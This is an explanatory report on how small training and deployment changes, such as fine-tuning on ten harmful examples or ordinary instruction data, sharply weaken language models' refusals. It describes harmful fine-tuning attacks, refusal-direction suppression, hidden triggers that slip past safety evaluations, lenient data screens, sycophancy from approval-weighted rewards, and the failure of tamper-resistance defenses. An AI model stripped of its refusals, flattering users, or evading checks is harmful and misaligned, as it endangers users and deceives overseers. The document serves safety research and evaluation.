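# Small training and deployment changes that sharply alter language model behavior

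## What sets a deployed model's behavior, and what counts as a small change

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Companies build assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude on these models and keep changing the models after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and such updates often combined many minor adjustments to the training process. Developers test a model before they release it, for example on whether it declines dangerous requests. Researchers and companies have documented cases in which a later change that looked minor, such as ten training examples or three lines of instructions, sharply altered behavior. Judging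 those cases requires knowing what produces a model's answer and how people measure a change and its effect.

### The path of one request

When a parent asks an assistant whether a one-year-old can stay home alone for a few hours, the request first reaches the serving stack, which is the routing, hardware, compilers and software that run the model and return its answers. One model may run on several kinds of machine, all of which should give answers of the same quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms. A fault in the serving stack can make answers worse even though nobody has retrained the model. This happened to Claude in August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

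Software then assembles the text that the model will receive, and the parent's question is only the last part of it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes first. The conversation history follows, and some products add notes saved from earlier conversations. Anything the software leaves out of this text can't influence the answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from running sessions, which the company said made the tool seem forgetful and repetitive (quoted in Willison, 2026). The system prompt is the quickest layer to edit. After a bad update, OpenAI rewrote it late on a Sunday night as a first fix, then began the full rollback on Monday. Edits can also do harm quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy and withdrew it four days later because,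 combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt the quality of the code Claude wrote.

The assembled text passes through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set and that stay fixed while the model serves users. Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The second, post-training, covers everything after that and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Because of post-training, the parent gets an answer with a warning in it and not, say, a list of further questions from a parenting forum.

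What comes out of the weights is still only a score $z_i$ for each possible next token. Decoding is the procedure that picks one. It usually involves a setting called temperature, $T$, which enters the probabilities like this:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69 and 31 percent at temperature 0.5, and as the temperature approaches 0, the likelier token's probability approaches 100 percent. A second setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation, so a different early word can change the rest of the answer. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator decides how much. Anthropic at one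 point lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to cut waiting times, and restored it after users complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

### How training moves the weights

Post-training at OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, which humans or existing models have written, and continues with reinforcement learning. Outside customers can fine-tune too, through a paid service or on a model whose weights are public. Each training example consists of a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task for $m$ examples as

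$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the target answers. A model produces an answer token by token, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. A target token that the model gives a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the sum, and one that it gives 50 percent adds 0.7, so training pushes hardest where the target differs most from what the model would have written. In one gradient step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes which way to shift every weight slightly to lower the sum, and moves the weights a short way in that direction.

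The sum includes only the $m$ examples. It has no term for how the model should answer other requests, so the formula doesn't determine how the model will answer them with its new weights.

Reinforcement learning works without target answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each score is a reward signal, and developers normally combine several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of conduct, and whether users like the answer. It gives no formula, but the simplest way to picture the combination is a weighted sum. As an invented example, suppose one signal rates the substance of an answer and another predicts the user's approval. A blunt "no" to the parent gets 0.9 for substance and 0.4 for approval, while a soothing answer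 gets 0.7 and 0.9. If only substance counts, training favors the blunt answer. If approval gets 30 percent of the weight and substance gets 70 percent, the blunt answer totals 0.75 and the soothing one 0.76, so training favors the soothing answer even though the substance signal hasn't changed.

Both kinds of training can adjust every weight in the model, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common shortcut, the low-rank adapter. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the method leaves $W_0$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The model then computes with

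$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank, and it can be very small. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing when training begins. The two thin matrices hold $r(d+k)$ numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained weights to 0.01 percent of the total, and the saved copy of the trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add the product $BA$ to the original matrix before deployment, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can subtract it later.

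### Measures of the change

People measure the size of a change to a model in training examples, gradient steps, money, the share of weights altered, or lines of text. These measures are largely unrelated. The best-known fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues was small by three of them. It used ten examples. On the open model Llama-2, it took five gradient steps, because all ten examples fit into one batch and training passed over them five times. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost less than 20 US cents.

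None of these figures measures how far the weights moved, which also depends on the learning rate, since that sets the length of each step. The share of weights trained is an especially unreliable measure, because an adapter with few trained numbers still changes practically every entry of the matrix it is added to. A rank-1 adapter, for example, trains one column and one row, and their product is a full matrix. The adapter's strength is set separately. Hu and colleagues multiply its contribution by a constant $\alpha$ divided by the rank. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, with $\alpha$ at 256, so by that rule its contribution was multiplied by 256.

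Editing the system prompt changes no weights, and a compiler bug has no natural size on any of these scales. OpenAI expected the April 2025 GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", but that was a prediction of the update's effect, not a measurement of the size of the change.

### Measures of the effect

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The easiest way to measure it is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can miss refusals and also count harmful answers as refusals. Qi and colleagues found that the search passed one answer as harmless because it contained the word "illegal", although it explained how to smuggle drugs onto a plane. They preferred a harmfulness rate. Their test set has 330 requests that the developers' usage policies forbid, 30 in each of 11 categories. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate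 is the share of answers that score 5.

Researchers measure a model's misalignment rate by asking it harmless questions. Rao and colleagues follow the usual procedure of asking eight questions and sampling 50 answers to each at temperature 1. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly whether it is helpful and ethical, and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes incoherent answers. In one experiment in *Position* (2026), a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 misaligned. That is 5.9 percent of the coherent answers and 4.5 percent of all of them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer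 only if it also lies outside the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad financial advice, for example, is expected to give bad financial advice.

Harmfulness and misalignment do not always occur together. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard test made of harmful requests, they saw no strong signal, so a developer who ran only that test could have missed the problem. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no dedicated test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. Task quality has the most tests, including MT-Bench, which rates general ability as an assistant from 1 to 10. A model can do well on such a test even if it no longer refuses harmful requests.

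### A model as judge

Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so most of these rates come from answers scored by a second language model. Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the usage policy, the forbidden request, the answer and a description of each score, then asked it to reason step by step and give a score. A refusal scores 1, and an answer that does exactly what the user asked scores 5. The prompt has to include the request because an answer's harm can depend on it. "It is okay if just a few hours" is harmless by itself but dangerous as a reply to the question about the one-year-old. Other researchers calculate the score from the probabilities the judge assigns to different numbers. If a judge puts 60 percent on 20 and 40 percent on 40, the recorded score is the weighted average, 28, which is just under the threshold for misalignment.

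The result depends heavily on the scoring tool. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had been trained on ten harmful examples, a toxicity filter flagged 1.5 percent of its answers, while the phrase search flagged 77 percent of the same answers and the GPT-4 judge 89 percent. The filter detects abusive language, and a polite set of instructions for malware contains none. Qi and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with their own for 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 on the simpler question of whether an answer was harmful.

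Part of the remaining error is random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts disagreed with the same model's majority verdict. The study had only 29 tasks and deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and the disagreement rate for the median task was only 4 to 6 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Averaging over many answers helps, but a rate of 5 percent measured from 400 answers still has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, and more if the answers to one question resemble each other.

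Repeating an evaluation does not correct for a judge that errs mostly in one direction. In a check of 500 answers in *SARSteer* (2025), human raters labeled 186 unsafe, while the judge labeled 226 unsafe. The judge missed 3 unsafe answers and flagged 43 safe ones. At the same error rates, it would flag nearly 14 percent of the answers from a model that never gave an unsafe one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a human-labeled sample to correct for this bias.

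Such a bias cancels out in a comparison of a model before and after an update only if the judge errs equally on both versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Their reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models and found them fairly steady on violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

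Some studies have found judges more reliable. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five models matched the consensus of human raters on 92 percent of 500 answers, and in *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with humans at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. The most useful finding in practice is probably from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. Over ten repeated runs, the judge's noise was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models, but about as large as the gap between neighbors in the ranking. A change from 4 to 6 percent may therefore well be judge noise, but a jump from 2 to 89 percent is not.

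The operator's other settings also have to stay the same. Qi and colleagues measured harmfulness rates between 1.8 and 5.5 percent for the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo under three system prompts, so they compared each fine-tuned model with the original under the same prompt.

### The presumption of similarity

Under the presumption of similarity, a developer, customer or regulator treats an updated model as behaving like its assessed predecessor unless there is evidence otherwise. They then rely on old test results instead of new ones as long as the change looks small, much as a new medical device can rely on its "substantial equivalence" to one already on the market. Whether a small change to a model's training or deployment produces only a small change in its behavior is an empirical question.

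## A few harmful training examples undo refusals

An early test of that presumption dates from October 2023. Qi and colleagues took two assistants that had gone through extensive safety training and fine-tuned each on a small set of forbidden requests with compliant answers. One assistant was GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI keeps its weights private, so the researchers could only upload data and choose the number of passes over it. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had published. They used 10, 50 or 100 examples, passed over them five times, and then gave each model the 330 forbidden requests in their test set, none of which had appeared in the training data. The harmfulness rates were:

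| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 6 of the 330 requests before training and to 293 after training on ten examples. For Llama-2, the count rose from 1 to 165. The models had not just memorized a few answers, since ten examples can't cover all 11 of the test's categories of harm.

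The researchers trained Llama-2 in batches of ten examples, taking five gradient steps with 10 examples, 25 with 50, and 50 with 100. Because going from 10 to 50 examples also meant five times as many steps, the table doesn't show whether the extra examples or the extra training raised Llama-2's rate from 50 to 80 percent. The rate was the same with 100 examples as with 50, and it hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of passes over the 100 examples.

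Qi and colleagues estimated that developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, while the ten-example training job at OpenAI cost less than 20 cents. The experiment measured only whether the models comply with harmful requests, not emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls emergent misalignment "a related but distinct failure mode".

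### Open models since 2023

Both models are old, but newer open models have not proved more resistant to tampering. In the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. They used nine attacks, most of which involved fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an answer complies with a harmful request and is specific and convincing.

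Training can also stop a model from refusing by badly damaging its abilities, which leaves it of little use to anyone. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this requirement and looked for the highest harmfulness score, the share of MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly fell from 59 to 18 percent.

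Even with the condition in place, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of these models, already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

Larger models were no safer. With 64 harmful examples and a low-rank adapter, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and its 8-billion-weight version 0.81. Hossain and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and they tested no model above 70 billion weights. Their figures also show what a persistent person could achieve after dozens of attempts, which is the right measure for a model that anyone can download but overstates the harm from a single careless run. StrongREJECT grades the quality of an answer, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean the same as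 Qi and colleagues' 88.8 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that removing a model's refusals takes a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Some rules count a modified model as new only if the modification used more than a set amount of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that removing refusals uses too little to reach any such threshold.

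The developer of an open model can't repair the damage afterwards either, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts its own model, by contrast, can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, as Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test*.

### What commercial services check

In 2023, OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded for fine-tuning, but its screen flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. Three public filters flagged between 4 and 17 percent of the requests and between 17 and 27 percent of the answers. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst possible score, so the harm was easy to detect and OpenAI's screen was too lenient.

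Providers have since added tests of the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a check in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The minimum size of a training file is still ten examples, the number that was enough to undo refusals in 2023. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the most advanced model its customers could tune, says that Microsoft screens the data before training and then holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. Customers can't change the thresholds.

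Neither guide gives the thresholds or the share of harmful models that the tests catch, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the services have become. Microsoft lists violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm as categories, but not malware or fraud, which are in Qi and colleagues' test set. A model that had lost its refusals only on malware and fraud could pass a test limited to Microsoft's four categories. Approval can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the same dataset, settings and random seed had once produced an approved model and later produced a rejected one. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

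Attacks can get past screening of training data. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) confirmed this with attacks that basic content moderation missed. The paper also introduced an automated auditor that caught 56.2 percent of adversarial fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. The auditor's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. If one job in a thousand were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs it would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly 95 percent of its alarms would be false.

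Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent on ordinary test requests, close to the original's 1.8 percent. Adding a hidden trigger to the same requests raised the rate to 63.3 percent.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not start new fine-tuning jobs from July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will happen on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's notice does not connect the closure with safety.

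Developers who publish their weights have to rely on legal terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for example, forbids users from disabling or removing a model's protective measures to produce prohibited content. The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer, but it doesn't stop a training run on someone else's computer.

### Why so little is enough

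Harmful fine-tuning can work without teaching a model anything new, because the very large text collection used in the first phase of training contains plenty of dangerous material, and safety training does not erase what the model learned from it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that such fine-tuning often removes refusals rather than adding new abilities. Removing refusals is a much smaller task, so ten examples may be enough to do it, even though they could hardly teach a model chemistry or programming.

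Qi and colleagues concluded from their five gradient steps that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. If post-training left deep protections behind, post-trained models should resist tampering better than base models, which have been through only the first phase of training. Hossain and colleagues tampered with both kinds in *TamperBench* and found little difference. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models resisted slightly better. The one with 4 billion weights averaged 0.76 for harmfulness across the malicious attacks, and its base model averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models refused about as often as the base models but ended up slightly more harmful at most sizes, apparently because they write better answers.

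Two findings from 2024 clarify in what sense safety training is shallow. First, Qi and colleagues argued in a later study that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Because a model picks each token to fit the text so far, it goes on to refuse after opening with an apology, but tends to keep complying once it has started.

The formula for fine-tuning shows why this would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model has a 99.9 percent chance of beginning with a refusal and a 0.1 percent chance of beginning with a compliant answer, but once it has begun to comply, it gives each further token of the compliant answer a 50 percent chance. Training on that answer minimizes a sum in which each token adds the negative natural log of its probability, so the opening token adds 6.9 and each later token adds only 0.7. Training therefore pushes hardest on the opening, and if the harmful examples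 all open with some form of agreement, they all push in the same direction.

The test method can make a change in behavior look more sudden than the change in the model that caused it. Qi and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. If the model is choosing between a refusal and a compliant opening, raising the probability of the compliant one from 0.1 to 49 percent has no visible effect, but a further rise to 51 percent turns the refusal into an answer. A rise in the harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent therefore doesn't prove that the underlying probabilities changed as much.

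The first few tokens of an answer evidently don't fully determine whether a model refuses. Kuo and colleagues made models begin their answers agreeably, without any further training, and counted how many harmful requests from a benchmark called BeaverTails the models then fulfilled. The share rose from 16 to 37 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but only from 13 to 20 percent in one with 8 billion, so the larger model still usually avoided a harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues used the same opening for every request, and a more elaborate one might have raised the shares further.

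The second finding concerns the inside of the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, $h$. A "direction" is another fixed list of the same length, $r$, and the sum

$$h \cdot r = \sum_i h_i r_i$$

measures how strongly the direction is present at that moment. Arditi and others reported in 2024 that refusal in safety-trained models depends on a single such direction. When they suppressed it, the models answered requests they would otherwise have declined. If one quantity among thousands decides whether a model refuses, then a change that affects little else can switch refusals off.

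Kuo and colleagues' experiments support this explanation more strongly than the one about first tokens. With the refusal direction suppressed, the Llama model with 8 billion weights fulfilled 85 percent of the BeaverTails requests instead of 13 percent. On two other benchmarks, the share rose from 5 and 7 percent to 97 percent. These figures overstate how reliably the method works, because the researchers tried 96 settings and counted a request as fulfilled if any one of them worked. On a model with added protection, a single setting chosen at random led the model to fulfill only 4 to 5 percent of requests. With one setting that had done well on other requests, the share was 58 percent on BeaverTails and 84 percent on the second benchmark, but only 8 percent on the third. So someone who searches for the direction can find it easily, but no single version of it accounts for all refusals.

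Results from smaller models support the same conclusion. Suppressing the refusal direction brought the model with 3 billion weights to 59 percent, and adding an agreeable opening raised that to 89 percent, so the two interventions seem to have worked on partly different things in this model. In the 8-billion model, the opening added only one percentage point. Kuo and colleagues also suppressed the refusal direction in a model with 1 billion weights and examined its internal states. Some harmful requests now looked harmless in those states, but the model still refused them.

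These results don't prove that harmful fine-tuning works through the same direction. Kuo and colleagues' interventions involved no training examples, and a training run can change anything that makes the target answers more likely. The two findings show that refusals have weak points and make it plausible that five gradient steps are enough to affect one.

### Attempts to build resistant models

A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can intervene during a customer's training run, for example by mixing in examples of refusals, or repair the model afterwards. The publisher of an open model has to build in the protection before release. The best-known attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which rehearses the attack. During training, the algorithm simulates harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and then adjusts the original so that it would still refuse afterwards.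 If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$ on the weights $\theta$, and the penalty $L$ is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, the method looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L\big(a(\theta)\big)\right]$$

with a further term that is meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The average runs only over the attacks that the developers simulate. In Kuo and colleagues' version these lasted 4 to 16 steps, and the formula offers no protection against an attack that goes on for longer or takes another form.

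SEAM, a newer method, adjusts a model's weights so that fine-tuning steps that improve harmful answers also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker should then end up with a model that is useless for any purpose.

These methods have done much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. Research on such defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, according to a 2025 review by Casper and others that Hossain and colleagues cite. When outsiders attacked the same kind of defense, the best one withstood several hundred steps. That is still far more than five, but a few hundred steps on a small model take little compute.

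Hossain and colleagues tested the protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had released. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Eight of those 27 percentage points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves, including TAR, to three models. On both post-trained models, four of the seven left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and harmfulness still mostly returned after an attack. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

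Hossain and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit other models, and some of these defenses were designed for weaker attacks. To address both points, they tuned two of the defenses against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data of which only 2 percent was harmful. One of the two, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defense. These defenses may therefore protect against a customer whose data happens to contain a few bad examples, but not against someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

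A defense against fine-tuning doesn't necessarily protect against other attacks. When Kuo and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in a SEAM-protected Llama model with 8 billion weights, the share of BeaverTails requests it fulfilled rose from 2 to 73 percent. With TAR, the share rose less, from 5 to 26 percent. When the researchers added this attack to those rehearsed during training, its success rate fell by 10 to 20 percent.

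Papers on newer methods claim improvements over TAR, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left these methods out of its comparison, in part because none came with a public model to test and because those papers' own results show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat the methods. All the defenses that Hossain and colleagues tested are meant to make refusals last. The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that losing refusals exposes less, but *TamperBench* has not yet tested that approach.

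## Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals

Most developers who fine-tune a model only want it to do some job better, and their training data contains nothing harmful. To find out what happens to refusals in this case, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They passed over each dataset once, and for Llama-2 they used the officially recommended settings. The harmfulness rates on their 330 forbidden requests rose every time:

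| Model | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after | Dolly, before | Dolly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18, and Llama-2 did so for 53, up from 1. Training on ten harmful examples had weakened refusals much more, with much less training. One pass over Dolly's nearly 15,000 examples in batches of 128 took Llama-2 more than 110 gradient steps, compared with five in the harmful run.

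In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the text from the first phase of training is responsible.

### Models tuned for medicine, law and finance

Companies fine-tune models on specialized data more often than on general instructions. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama model with 3 billion weights that was fine-tuned on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. The model refused 57.5 percent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, down from 87.0 percent before fine-tuning, and explained, for instance, how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge would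 have seen little wrong.

Other specialist training has done less harm. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained low-rank adapters for three small models on about 9,500 medical, 15,000 legal or 15,000 financial examples. One model, TinyLlama, had refused nothing to begin with. For the other two, these are the shares of 200 HarmBench requests that the model did not refuse, averaged over three runs:

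| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The medical examples were mostly multiple-choice exam questions. Conversations in which a doctor answers whatever the patient asks may weaken refusals more. That would help explain the larger loss in *SafeTune*, but the two studies also used different models.

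After training on legal data, Llama 3.2 1B answered 10.2 percent of the harmful requests, according to Paramkusham's corrected count. The first version of the paper reported 70.2 percent because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had begun to write its refusals with a curly one.

Medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the result depended on model size. Refusals are only one aspect of safety in medicine. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*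 (2026), a medically tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six clinical measures, including the handling of contradictory information and equal treatment of demographic groups.

### Training settings and random seeds

Two developers can train the same model on the same data and end up with very different refusal rates if they choose different learning rates or batch sizes. The batch size is the number of examples the algorithm averages over before each gradient step. With small batches, each step is more erratic because it depends on fewer examples, and a pass over the data takes more steps. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate above the recommended value and made the batches smaller, Llama-2 generally lost more of its refusals.

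Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. After they fine-tuned Llama-2 on the Dolly dataset, the model at first gave unsafe answers to 15.96 percent of harmful requests. Changing the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, and accumulating gradients from several batches before each update, reduced this to 4.62 percent, with similar scores on the general-ability test MT-Bench.

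To rule out the possibility that gentle settings seem safer only because the model learns less, Kim and colleagues lowered the learning rate and made more passes over the data. Unsafe answers fell from 15.56 to 8.56 percent, and the MT-Bench score stayed about the same or improved. The unsafe-answer rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can miscount. A developer using the method also has to test refusals under several settings, because MT-Bench scores barely differ between good and bad settings.

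Even with identical settings, the effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends partly on chance. Training software uses a random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different seeds. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

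Every fine-tuned model still fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the original, but a single training run could give a poor estimate of the size of the increase. A response that counts as fulfilling a request also isn't always harmful. When asked for insults to use on a relative, the Llama model made a feeble remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfillment.

### Training that cost little or no safety

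Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training than before. The researchers found a reference to a safety evaluation in the training log and suspect that OpenAI had added protections. Since OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains a model, the result may reflect those protections more than any resilience in the model itself.

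The choice of dataset can make just as much difference. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ORCA, another harmless collection of instructions. The model gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples, and answered 0.19 percent of harmful requests unsafely after training on 50,000. Its MT-Bench scores were 4.83 and 5.04, respectively, compared with 3.88 after training on Dolly. Developers therefore don't have to give up refusals to get a more useful model.

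Reinforcement learning may also be gentler than supervised fine-tuning, at least on tasks with answers that a program can check. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyze training that rewards correct solutions to math or programming problems and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. For a given prompt, let $g(r)$ be the chance that a line of reasoning $r$ leads to a correct answer, $s(r)$ the chance that it leads to a safe one, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each $r$ by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The average safety of the answers then changes by

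$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w]}$$

If correctness and safety are unrelated, their covariance is zero and, under the formula, safety stays the same. But the formula treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update on math problems can still affect its answer to a request for malware.

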